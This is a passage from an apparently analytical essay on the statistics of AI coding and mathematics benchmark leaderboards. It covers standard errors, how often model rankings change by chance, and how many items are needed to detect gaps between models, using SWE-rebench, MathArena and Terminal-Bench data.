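| Largest, using the score alone | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

The fall is less than one standard error, whatever the individual results were. If GPT-4.1 were equally good at both months' kind of task, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, at least a third of the time.

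The published errors can also be used to estimate where in the range the true figure lies. If *s* is the published standard error over five runs, then

full variance ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* − 4*s*²

This gives about 4.0 points for January, 3.7 for March and April, and 5.5 for the difference. The shortcut works only if *s* is accurate, and five runs often give a poor estimate of it. For the January score of Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, with a published error of 1.81, the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible. The bounds from pass@5 don't have this problem.

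The same calculation for all 13 models shows how an error bar that includes only run-to-run noise can mislead. The last column uses the smallest possible full error, which makes each change as likely as possible to look real.

| Model | Change in points | Change in published standard errors | Change in full standard errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −4.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
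| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | +2.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | +1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | −1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | +0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +3.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
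| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-4.1's fall is the second most significant change when measured with the published errors. The most significant is Llama-3.3-70B's rise of 4.7 standard errors, but the model did not improve between the two scores. Each of a model's five runs covered all 294 tasks, so its January score and its later score come from the same runs and differ only in which tasks they include. With the full errors, no model's change reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

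Llama-3.3-70B's published errors are probably too small, which makes its rise look more significant than it is. Its scores and pass@5 figures imply 48 successes across 18 January tasks and 59 across 24 later ones. Even if those successes were distributed among the tasks in the way that minimizes randomness, the run-to-run errors would be about 0.6 and 0.8 points, compared with the published 0.44 and 0.47. Within the limits set by the pass@5 figures, the rise is between two and three run-to-run standard errors, which is still large for a model that didn't change.

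GPT-4.1's fall relative to other models is no clearer than its absolute fall. The relative comparison is arguably fairer, because all the models faced the same change in tasks. Nine of the 13 models improved on the later tasks, so these were probably not harder in general. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek-V3-0324 shrank by 4 points, from 9.4 to 5.4, but the first section's rule of thumb, with the variance evenly split, gives this change a standard error of about 4.5 points.

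The published errors support the claim that GPT-4.1 does worse on those 105 tasks than on those 117, and another five runs would very probably show the same. But Badertdinov and colleagues split the tasks by date to study trends over time and signs of contamination, which both concern more than these particular tasks. For those broader questions, the data are compatible with both no decline and a decline of more than 10 points.

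### Stating the target and publishing item results

Maintainers could settle most of this dispute by stating beside each score which questions it is meant to represent. For SWE-rebench, these could be "Python issues filed on GitHub in these months that pass our filters". Readers could then also see what no error bar covers. The first set excluded fixes to more than three files, so even a perfect interval would not apply to larger changes.

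They could then show a standard error for each target without any extra runs. For GPT-4.1's January entry, it would be 0.8 points for these tasks and about 4 for tasks like them. A developer checking whether a new version of an agent still works would use the first figure, and someone choosing a model for next month's bugs would use the second.

The second requirement is item-level results, which Wang also recommends publishing. A table could have one row for each model on each item, with the item's date, its source, the number of runs and the number of successes. Readers could use it to compare models in pairs, calculate both errors for each score and account for related items. The 294 SWE-rebench tasks come from 169 projects, so some share a codebase, and treating them all as independent may make even the full errors above too small.

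Some teams already publish enough to do this. White and colleagues released LiveBench's questions and the models' answers, and MathArena's website has nearly all of its models' outputs, with the main exception of Project Euler, whose rules forbid publishing the answers. A table showing only which numbered questions each model got right would reveal no answers, so maintainers could publish one even for Project Euler or for questions they still keep private. With such a table for SWE-rebench, readers could replace the range of 4.6 to 5.7 points for GPT-4.1 with a single figure.

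## How much rank movement between releases is noise

The wide errors in the previous section also affect ranks. A model can change rank between two releases for four reasons. The new items may happen to suit it better or worse than the old ones (item-sampling noise). Its answers to the same items may vary (run-to-run noise). The maintainers may have started collecting a different kind of item, such as harder bugs or more geometry, or changed the test set-up, such as the prompt or the time limit.

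Only the first two are noise. A change in the items or the set-up affects ranks only if it helps some models more than others. A release that is harder by the same amount for every model lowers the scores but doesn't change their order.

Ranks also move when models join or leave the board, so it is best to compare only models in both releases. Even then, the same name may refer to different systems. In January 2026, the agent program Junie ran mainly on Gemini 3 Flash in its SWE-rebench evaluation. The maintainers later reran the February tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as Junie's main model.

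### How often two releases disagree by chance

Suppose model B is truly better than model A by *d*, and exactly one of them solves a share *q* of the items. With *n* items, the paired standard error of the gap is √((*q* − *d*²)/*n*), as in the first section. If the measured gap roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that the weaker model comes out ahead is

*P* = Φ(−*d* / standard error)

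where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Two independent releases disagree if the weaker model leads on exactly one of them, so

chance of disagreement = 2*P*(1 − *P*)

The table uses a disagreement rate of 0.2 and single runs.

| True gap | Items | Weaker model ahead | Two releases disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 | 38% | 47% |
| 2 points | 110 | 32% | 43% |
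| 2 points | 500 | 16% | 27% |
| 5 points | 50 | 21% | 34% |
| 5 points | 110 | 12% | 21% |
| 5 points | 500 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 points | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 points | 110 | 1% | 2% |

Two releases would rank a pair of equally good models in opposite orders 50% of the time. With 50 items per release and a 2-point gap between the models, the two releases agree on the order only slightly more than half the time. In a single release, the weaker model is strictly ahead about 32% of the time and tied about 12% of the time. The formula splits exact ties evenly between the models.

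Repeated runs help only a little with gaps this small. If items and runs contribute equally to the paired variance, five runs reduce the 47% to 45%, and unlimited runs reduce it to 44%.

On the SWE-rebench leaderboard in December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6% on 48 tasks, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro at 56.5%. Even if Flash's true lead were exactly that large, Pro would come out ahead on another 48 tasks more than 40% of the time. SWE-rebench's maintainers pointed out that Google had found the same order on SWE-bench Verified, which is better evidence because that benchmark has about ten times as many tasks.

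### GLM 4.5 in four mathematics contests

MathArena's 2025 results contain much larger movements. Among the 12 models in Balunovic and colleagues' main table, GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has the widest range of ranks, from second to ninth.

| Contest | Problems | GLM 4.5's score | Rank among 12 | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 93.3% | 2 | 11.7 points |
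| BRUMO | 30 | 92.5% | 4 | 15.0 points |
| HMMT | 30 | 77.5% | 8 | 25.0 points |
| CMIMC | 40 | 71.3% | 9 | 31.9 points |

GLM 4.5's two high ranks come from the contests where the models' scores were closest. Each model gave 120 answers on the AIME, and GLM 4.5 got 112 right. Five fewer correct answers would have left it tied for sixth. Its low ranks are less sensitive to a few answers, since on HMMT it was 13 correct answers behind the model in sixth place.

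HMMT was also especially hard for the weaker models. The six models with the best overall averages scored 91.0% on the AIME and 90.3% on HMMT, while the other six fell from 87.1% to 74.3%. GLM 4.5 is in the second group, and its score fell by 15.8 points, only 3 more than the group's. Its HMMT score is therefore about what one would expect, and its second place on the AIME is the unusual result.

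The mix of subjects explains very little of this. Balunovic and colleagues sorted the problems into algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. GLM 4.5 was much better at algebra (94.4%) than at geometry (75.6%), but the proportions of the four subjects were similar in every contest. If GLM 4.5 had scored its average for each subject in every contest, its four contest scores would all have been between 81% and 84%.

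GLM 4.5 went from 2.5 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4 on the AIME to 15 points behind it on HMMT. Under the first section's rule of thumb, with the variance evenly split, that 17.5-point shift is about 2.7 standard errors. It would be strong evidence of a real difference if someone had chosen this comparison in advance. But 12 models and four contests allow 396 such comparisons (66 pairs of models times 6 pairs of contests), and chance alone would produce about three shifts this large. The movement most likely reflects both noise among many models and a real difference in how well each contest separates them.

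One movement in the full results is too large to be noise. A version of Qwen3 labelled 2507-Think scored 92.5% on the AIME, third of 51 models, and 45.8% on BRUMO, last of 32. The fall is more than four standard errors even if the repeated runs removed no noise, and the other models scored about as well on BRUMO as on the AIME. A fault in the testing is a plausible cause. Balunovic and colleagues check for suspiciously short outputs because the company serving a model may cut its answers off, so they sometimes rerun a model with a different provider.

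### SWE-rebench in January and February 2026

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.9% and GLM-5 at 42.1%, a gap of 10.8 points. By February, the gap on the leaderboard was 2.5 points, at 65.3% to 62.8%. GLM-5 appears to have almost caught up in a month.

Part of the change comes from a labelling error. According to AI-Radar, the 52.9% score belongs to Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% in SWE-rebench's standard agent, and AIgazine's *Real-World Coding Performance Takes Center Stage* gives the same figure. The like-for-like gap in January was therefore 9.6 points, and it shrank by 7.1 points.

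The two sets share no tasks, because each covers a separate month. January's scores are consistent with 48 tasks attempted five times each, with Opus 4.6 succeeding in 124 of the 240 attempts and GLM-5 in 101. In February, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 186 of 285 attempts and GLM-5 in 179.

The published error estimates are about one point per score and include only run-to-run noise. If that were the only noise, a shift of 7.1 points would be highly significant. With item-sampling noise included, the shift has a standard error of about 7.4 points by the same rule of thumb, and chance would then produce a shift at least this large about a third of the time.

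That estimate would be too high if the two models solved nearly the same tasks. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks in all five runs and GLM-5 solved 30, and each failed 17 tasks every time. If both failed the same 17, the paired error could be far smaller, but the totals aren't enough to tell. For the shift to be significant at the 5% level, the variance per task would have to be less than a quarter of the rule-of-thumb value, which is unlikely for models from different companies.

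AI-Radar and Wizwand give January scores for nine models that the standard agent also ran in February. Of the 36 possible pairs of these models, 7 changed order. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GLM-5 by 47.1% to 42.1% in January but trailed it by 60.0% to 62.8% in February. If we treat each pair's average gap over the two months as its true gap, the formula above, adjusted for five runs, gives an estimate of about 10 reversals from noise alone. The order of these nine models therefore changed no more than we would expect from noise.

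The gaps between these models also changed less than the rule of thumb predicts. From January to February, the typical change was 4.4 points, compared with a prediction of about 7.5. The models probably solve more of the same tasks than the rule assumes. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 changed by 1.6 times the typical amount, which is large but not extraordinary.

Another of the seven reversals shows the danger of explaining a gap too early. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%. In its notes for that month, SWE-rebench wrote that K2 Thinking substantially outperformed K2.5, and advised readers to weigh this gain in quality against the time and tokens (the chunks of text that models process) it may require. The gap was 14 of 240 attempts, equivalent to about three tasks. In February, K2.5 led by 58.5% to 57.4%.

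### Did the new set-up help GLM-5?

The February changes to the prompt, step limit and function descriptions may still have caused GLM-5's rise. GLM-5 gained 20.7 points and Kimi K2.5 gained 20.6, while the other seven models in this comparison gained between 12.9 and 17.4.

Several results count against the step limit as the explanation, although it seems the most promising one at first. In October 2025, the maintainers reported that GLM-4.6, an earlier model in the same family, hit the limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5 and might do better without it. But GLM-5 used the fewest tokens per problem among the leading open models in January, so the limit probably didn't cut off many of its attempts. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 154 turns per problem after the limit was removed, so it should have benefited most, yet its gain of 14.4 points was below the nine models' average. In an earlier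 test with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, doubling the limit to 160 steps raised the score only from 36.3% to 38.3%.

Noise alone is enough to explain the shift. The added function descriptions may also have contributed by helping GLM-5 more than Opus 4.6, but the published totals don't separate tasks with descriptions from those without.

The effect of the set-up is much clearer on Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on it with two agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and the simpler Terminus-2. Under the standard time limits, Codex scored about 20 points higher. With 32 times as much time, most of the difference disappeared, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Changing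 the time limit between releases could therefore reorder the entries far more than sampling noise would.

Changing the limits does not always reorder the top models. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks from people's real work with an agent program called OpenClaw, then rescored the results under different time limits. The average score was 53.3% at five minutes, 55.8% at ten and 56.2% at fifteen, but the order of the top four models stayed the same.

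### What a high rank correlation can hide

Maintainers often summarise the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

where *N* is the number of models. White and colleagues report a correlation above 0.997 between LiveBench's original version and its first update, and again between the first and second updates. They conclude that the rankings stayed consistent. Over both updates, the average score fell by about 1.2%, which they attribute to harder questions.

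These correlations don't show whether a fresh sample would give the same ranking, because most of the questions stayed the same in both updates. Models at the top can also change places even when the correlation is this high. In a ranking of 40 models, the number in White and colleagues' full results, reversing the top four would add up to only 20 in squared rank changes and leave the correlation at 0.998. If 15 pairs of neighbours swapped places, 30 of the 40 models would move, and the correlation would still be above 0.997.

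Most of the correlation comes from models that nobody would confuse. If *S* is the standard deviation of the models' true abilities and *e* is that of the noise in each score, the correlation between the scores on two independent releases is about

*S*² / (*S*² + *e*²)

With 50 items and a paired variance of 0.2, *e* is about 4.5 points. The test is equally noisy for all models, but the expected correlation is 0.95 across a field with a spread of 20 points and only 0.16 among leaders with a spread of 2 points.

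MathArena's rankings are less consistent across contests when the models are closer in ability. Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC for models that score from 3% to 95% on the AIME, and take this as a sign that a single contest is representative. The correlations are lower for the 12 models in the main table, and close to zero or negative for the six with the best averages.

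| Contests | Top 12 models | Top 6 models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT | 0.63 | −0.15 |
| AIME and CMIMC | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| HMMT and CMIMC | 0.71 | −0.34 |

The correlations in the last column are somewhat too low because the top six models were chosen by their average across these contests, so a model that did badly in one could only get into the group by doing well in others. With only six models, the correlations are also very rough estimates. Still, the order of the leaders in one contest was almost no guide to their order in the next. Any of these contests can reliably distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but not from Grok 4.

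Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version, 2.1. In one task, for example, the tests failed any agent that changed a single byte of a database file, although this restriction wasn't in the instructions. They ran 19 agents on both versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places. Even reversing the order of the top five agents, with the rest unchanged, would give a slightly higher correlation, 0.965.

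Most of the tasks were the same in both versions, so this correlation is also weak evidence of how the agents would rank on 89 new tasks. Not all the movement is noise. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 climbed three places, and its score rose by over 7 points more than the general trend predicted. Success rates on five of the repaired tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. When a repair like this changes the order of two agents, the new order is probably more accurate, though a reader who saw only the two rankings might attribute the change to chance.

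### A test that would separate the causes

The cheapest experiment would measure only the effect of the set-up. SWE-rebench's maintainers could rerun Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 on the February tasks with the old prompt and step limit, and without the added function descriptions. Since the tasks would be the same, any change in the gap between the models beyond run-to-run noise would come from the set-up. Five runs of each model would cost about $540 if the leaderboard's listed prices are for one attempt.

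Separating the other causes requires the same models, in the same set-up, on several releases that share no items. It also requires each model's result on every item. A shuffling test can then show how much movement noise would cause:

1. Count the pairs of models that change order from one release to the next.
2. Put the items from all the releases together, keeping every model's results on an item attached to it.
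3. Deal the items at random into new releases of the original sizes, and count the reversals again.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.

If the real count is typical of the shuffled counts, sampling and run-to-run noise are enough to explain the movement. If it is higher than nearly all of them, the kind of item has changed in a way that favours some models. The shuffle should keep tasks from the same software project together. February's 57 tasks came from 46 projects, so some shared a project.

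With several runs per item, the first section's variance formula also separates run-to-run noise from item-sampling noise.

Comparing the content of two releases is easier but less informative. Lv and colleagues built a second set of RealClawBench tasks from a later period and compared the two periods by type of task, length of conversation, tools available and tools used. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. No difference exceeded 0.041 bits, so the mix had hardly changed. However, two sets with the same mix can still favor different models. The second set also has only 34 tasks, compared with 281 in the first, so its ranking would be noisy.

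The shuffling test needs a lot of data to find small effects. Suppose a changing mix of items moves the true gap between two models by about 3 points from month to month. With 50 tasks a month and a paired variance of 0.2, noise alone moves the measured gap by 6.3 points, and the two together move it by 7.0. Telling 7.0 from 6.3 with a single pair of models would take more than 200 monthly releases. Using all the pairs on a leaderboard would help, although pairs that share a model aren't fully independent.

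Few leaderboards have published suitable data. A Stanford University database has item-level results for 6,271 of the SWE-rebench tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues collected, but for only one agent, so it can't be used to compare ranks. MathArena is a better place to start because its maintainers have published answers to the same 130 problems from all 12 models in the main table.

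## How many questions a stable comparison needs

The shuffling test can show whether past rankings moved more than noise alone would explain. Before a release, maintainers need to know how many questions will keep the noise small enough. The number depends mostly on the smallest gap they want to detect, and detecting the gaps at the top of most leaderboards takes far more than a month's supply of new questions.

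### Power and sample size

Suppose a maintainer calls a gap real when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% test. If two models are equally good, the maintainer will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The maintainer can also miss a difference when one model is better. The test's power is the chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

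A true gap of 1.96 standard errors is too small for that. The measured gap falls below the true one half the time, so the power would be only 50%. In 80% of samples, the measured gap is no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap, so the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With the paired standard error from the first section, this means

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( (*q* − *d*²) / *n* )

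where *d* is the true gap, *q* is the disagreement rate and *n* is the number of items. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

| True gap | Items if *q* = 0.2 | Months at 50 items a month | Items if *q* = 0.1 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 3 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 5 points | 620 | 12 | 310 | 6 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 35 | 860 | 17 |
| 2 points | 3,920 | 78 | 1,950 | 39 |

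Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items. By Wang's rule of thumb, a disagreement rate of 0.2 corresponds to two models that each solve about 72% of the items, and a rate of 0.1 to two that each solve about 89%. The leading models on SWE-rebench solve about 60%, so by the same rule their disagreement rate would be 0.24, and the item counts in the first column would rise by about a fifth.

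In a similar case, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, assuming a variance of 1/9 per question and no randomness in the answers. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

A reader may only need to know which of two models is better, without needing a significant result. For the better model to come first 95% of the time, the true gap has to be 1.64 standard errors. That takes about a third as many items as 80% power does, or 210 items for a 5-point gap and 600 for a 3-point gap. But two releases of that size would still rank the models in different orders about 10% of the time. With enough items for 80% power, the weaker model would come first in only about one release in 400.

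### What existing sets can detect

The formula can also be turned round to give the smallest gap that a set of *n* items detects with 80% power:

*d* = √( 7.84*q* / (*n* + 7.84) )

| Items | A set of about this size | Gap if *q* = 0.2 | Gap if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One MathArena contest | 20 points | none |
| 50 | A month of SWE-rebench | 16 points | none |
| 110 | SWE-rebench's spring 2026 batch | 12 points | 8 points |
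| 300 | SWE-bench-Live Lite | 7 points | 5 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | LiveBench | 4 points | 3 points |

The gap between two models can't be larger than their disagreement rate. At a rate of 0.1, the formula requires gaps of more than 10 points on 30 or 50 items, so sets that small cannot reach 80% power. The 20-point gap in the first row, at a rate of 0.2, is also too small for 80% power, even though it means that the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does plus another fifth of the items. The normal approximation is poor with so few disagreements, and an exact test on 30 items would detect such a gap only 57% of the time.

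Small sets also exaggerate the gaps they detect. On 50 items, a true 5-point gap is statistically significant about 12% of the time, and only when the measured gap is at least 12 points. Anyone who reports only the significant results from monthly releases will therefore report gaps more than twice their true size.

The usual statistics apply to very hard tasks once models solve some of them, so difficulty alone doesn't justify a small sample. Many tests of AI agents have well under 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100, so Wang considers whether very hard tasks might need smaller samples because nobody solves them by luck. One success on an important open problem would be convincing, but such successes are so rare that most attempts provide no information.

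The formula supports part of the argument. If one model solves 5% of a set of very hard tasks and the other solves none, the disagreement rate is also 5%, and detecting the gap takes about 150 tasks instead of 620. Hard tasks help when all the disagreements favour one model, but most of that advantage disappears if each model solves a few tasks that the other misses. Wang suggests getting more information from each hard task than a single pass or fail, and marking the intermediate steps might be one way to do it.

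### Comparing every pair on a board

A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs. With the Bonferroni correction, each gap has to be 3.26 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The number of items rises in the ratio

(3.26 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.1

so detecting a 5-point gap between any two of the ten takes about 1,330 items instead of 620.

| Models on the board | Pairs | Multiply the number of items by |
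|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 435 | 2.8 |
| 51 | 1,275 | 3.1 |

The multiplier grows slowly, so a board with enough items to compare ten models needs only about 50% more to compare 51. With these numbers of items, the test still has an 80% chance of detecting the gap between any given pair, but a lower chance of detecting every real gap on the board. If each of ten models is just detectably better than the next, the test will miss about two of the nine neighbouring gaps.

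Maintainers can plan fewer comparisons to avoid most of the extra questions needed to correct for multiple comparisons. If for a given release they test only whether one named newcomer beats the previous leader, they make one comparison and need no correction. But they have to choose the pair before seeing the results. If they pick the two closest models afterwards and test only those, they still need the correction.

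### Related items count for less

All these numbers are for independent items, but items often come in clusters, such as several bugs from one software project. Each extra item in a cluster adds less information than an unrelated item.

Miller recommends a standard error that allows for clusters. For every two items in the same cluster, multiply the amounts by which the model's marks on them differ from its average mark. The product is positive if the model did unusually well on both or unusually badly on both. Then

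clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of these products) / *n*²

with each pair counted in both orders. To compare two models, use the difference between their marks on each item instead of one model's marks. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and nothing changes. If they always get the same mark, a whole cluster counts as a single item.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. It equals the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

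| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is only about a third as informative. On MGSM, ten translations of one problem provide about as much information as three separate problems.

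When planning a release there are no results yet, but a simple formula gives an estimate. If every cluster has *m* items and the marks within a cluster have a correlation of *r*, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

MGSM's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. SWE-rebench's 57 tasks for February 2026 came from 46 GitHub repositories, each holding a project's code. If tasks from the same repository were as correlated as MGSM's translations, the 57 tasks would be equivalent to about 51 independent ones if no repository supplied more than two, and about 35 if one supplied twelve. The true correlation between these tasks could be much lower, since two different bugs have less in common than two translations of one problem.

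Clustering matters more for the older benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, while the first SWE-bench-Live set took 1,319 from 93. If each repository contributed the same number of tasks, even a correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same repository would make the two sets equivalent to about 165 and 800 independent tasks. Adding more bugs from the same 12 projects would have diminishing returns, because the effective size could never exceed 12/0.05, or 240. This limit applies if the score is meant to represent software projects in general. For a claim about those 12 projects alone, the features that tasks from the same project share are part of what the benchmark measures.

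The questions in a mathematics contest may also form a cluster, since the same people choose them all. Miller's formula can't correct for that with only one contest. The differences between a model's score on each question and its average score add up to zero, so treating the whole contest as one cluster gives a standard error of zero. Estimating how much contests differ requires results from many of them.

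### What repeated runs can save

Let ω² be the variance between items of the true difference between two models' solve rates, and let σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² be the variances of their individual answers. With *K* runs of each model, Miller's sample-size formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / *d*²

More runs don't reduce ω², so *n* can't fall below 7.84ω²/*d*². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6.

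If items and runs contribute equally to the paired variance, five runs per item reduce the number of items needed by 40%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than half. A 5-point gap at a disagreement rate of 0.2 then requires 370 items instead of 620, and at least 310 however many runs are used. Five runs take more computing, at 1,850 attempts per model instead of 620. This can still be worthwhile for a live benchmark, because the maintainers can run more attempts but can't add questions to last month's contests.

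With 57 tasks, five runs and a disagreement rate of 0.24, the smallest detectable gap between SWE-rebench's leaders is about 13.5 points. Only the bottom seven of the 34 entries on the February board trailed first place by more than that.

The rule of thumb may be too pessimistic. Between January and February, the gaps between nine models on SWE-rebench changed by 4.4 points, compared with the 7.5 expected under the rule. Taken literally, these figures imply that the true paired variance is about a third of what the rule assumes, and that a 5-point gap would take about 150 tasks with five runs instead of 450. But a variance estimate from nine models and two months is very rough, and one more month of data could easily double it. The maintainers could settle this by calculating the paired variance from the item-level results they already have.

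### The newest model has the fewest valid items

One model with a recent training cutoff shortens the clean window for every model on the board. Suppose the training data of models A, B and C ended twelve months, nine months and one month ago, and the benchmark gains 50 items a month. The window that is clean for all three has 50 items. A comparison of A and B alone could use nine months, or 450 items, which would reduce the smallest detectable gap between them from 16 points to 6. Maintainers could give each pair the longest window that is clean for both models, so that only the comparisons with C would be imprecise. But the results could then conflict, because A could beat B on the nine-month set while B beats C and C beats A on the one-month set.

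The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that models don't stay relevant long enough for time alone to fix the shortage of new questions. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

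A leaderboard that adds 50 questions a month gains about 80 in seven weeks. With 80 questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 13 points if each model answers each question once, or about 10.5 points if it answers five times. Unless the training data ended well before release, a typical leader loses first place before there are enough new questions to show that it was 10 points better than the runner-up. Detecting a 5-point lead within seven weeks would take about 385 new questions a month with single runs, or 230 with five.

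Some of those 17 changes may be noise. In a table from Epoch AI whose latest models date from June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but the interval around each score is more than 11 points wide. The two scores may share some of their error, so the gap between them could be more certain than either score. Even so, a lead of 0.3 points would be hard to confirm with any live benchmark.

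### Can maintainers collect more?

Current live benchmarks add about 40 to 85 items a month, and the first SWE-bench-Live set is at the top of that range. To build that set, Zhang and colleagues started with 8,577 popular Python repositories. Filters for activity, language and licence left 2,609, and only 93 of these contributed tasks that passed every check.

Badertdinov and colleagues automatically collected more than 21,000 Python tasks, mainly for training agents, while the leaderboard has 860 curated ones. Even if all 860 were clean for both models, a comparison using single runs could detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

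*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended automatic collection to 20 programming languages. It started from pull requests, the code changes that developers propose to a project on GitHub.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
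| From suitable repositories | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Working set-up and at least one test that the fix turns from fail to pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The final tasks span 2014 to 2025 and average about 220 a month. About 48 a month are in Python, close to the size of SWE-rebench's monthly sets. The average is a poor guide to any particular month, but it suggests that adding languages other than Python could raise the supply about fourfold. With five runs, 220 items a month would be almost enough to detect a 5-point lead within seven weeks.

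More suitable repositories are lost at installation than at any other step. An AI agent has to work out how to build each project and run its tests, and it succeeded for about a fifth of the repositories. The researchers allowed one attempt per repository to save computing. In a trial on 103 tasks from older benchmarks, the best agent succeeded 27% of the time on a single attempt, but ten attempts produced at least one success on 63% of the tasks. More attempts could therefore roughly double the supply of questions without lowering any standard.

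Checking quality is harder to scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, 68 expert annotators took about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, or about 136 a month. SWE-rebench V2 uses language models instead. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues tested their filter for unclear issues against human judgements of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. With the instructions they chose, 83% of the issues it rejected were unclear, but it caught only about 10% of the unclear ones. The full filter has three models judge each issue and keeps only those all three accept, so it should catch more. Some remaining tasks have other faults, such as tests that require a function name that isn't in the issue.

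Tasks that no model can solve add nothing to the gap between models, just like tasks that every model solves. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the benchmark needs 25% more tasks to compensate. Tasks with random outcomes do more damage because they add disagreements unrelated to ability. If the result is a coin toss on a tenth of the tasks, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 42% more tasks.

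With both faults together, the number of tasks needed roughly doubles, so 220 automatically collected tasks a month would be about as informative as 110 perfect ones, still more than twice the current supply. Adding tasks only compensates for faults that affect all models equally. If the hidden function names favour a model that has seen the project before, every additional task repeats the same bias.

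Adding languages also changes what the score measures. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues ran seven models three times on 60 tasks in each of five languages. In Python, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.1% and GLM-4.7 scored 27.2%, but in Go, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15.0% and GLM-4.7 scored 17.2%. Both gaps could be noise, since the smallest detectable gap on 60 tasks with three runs is about 13 points. But if the difference between languages is real, a combined score would be more precise but less useful to someone who writes only Python.

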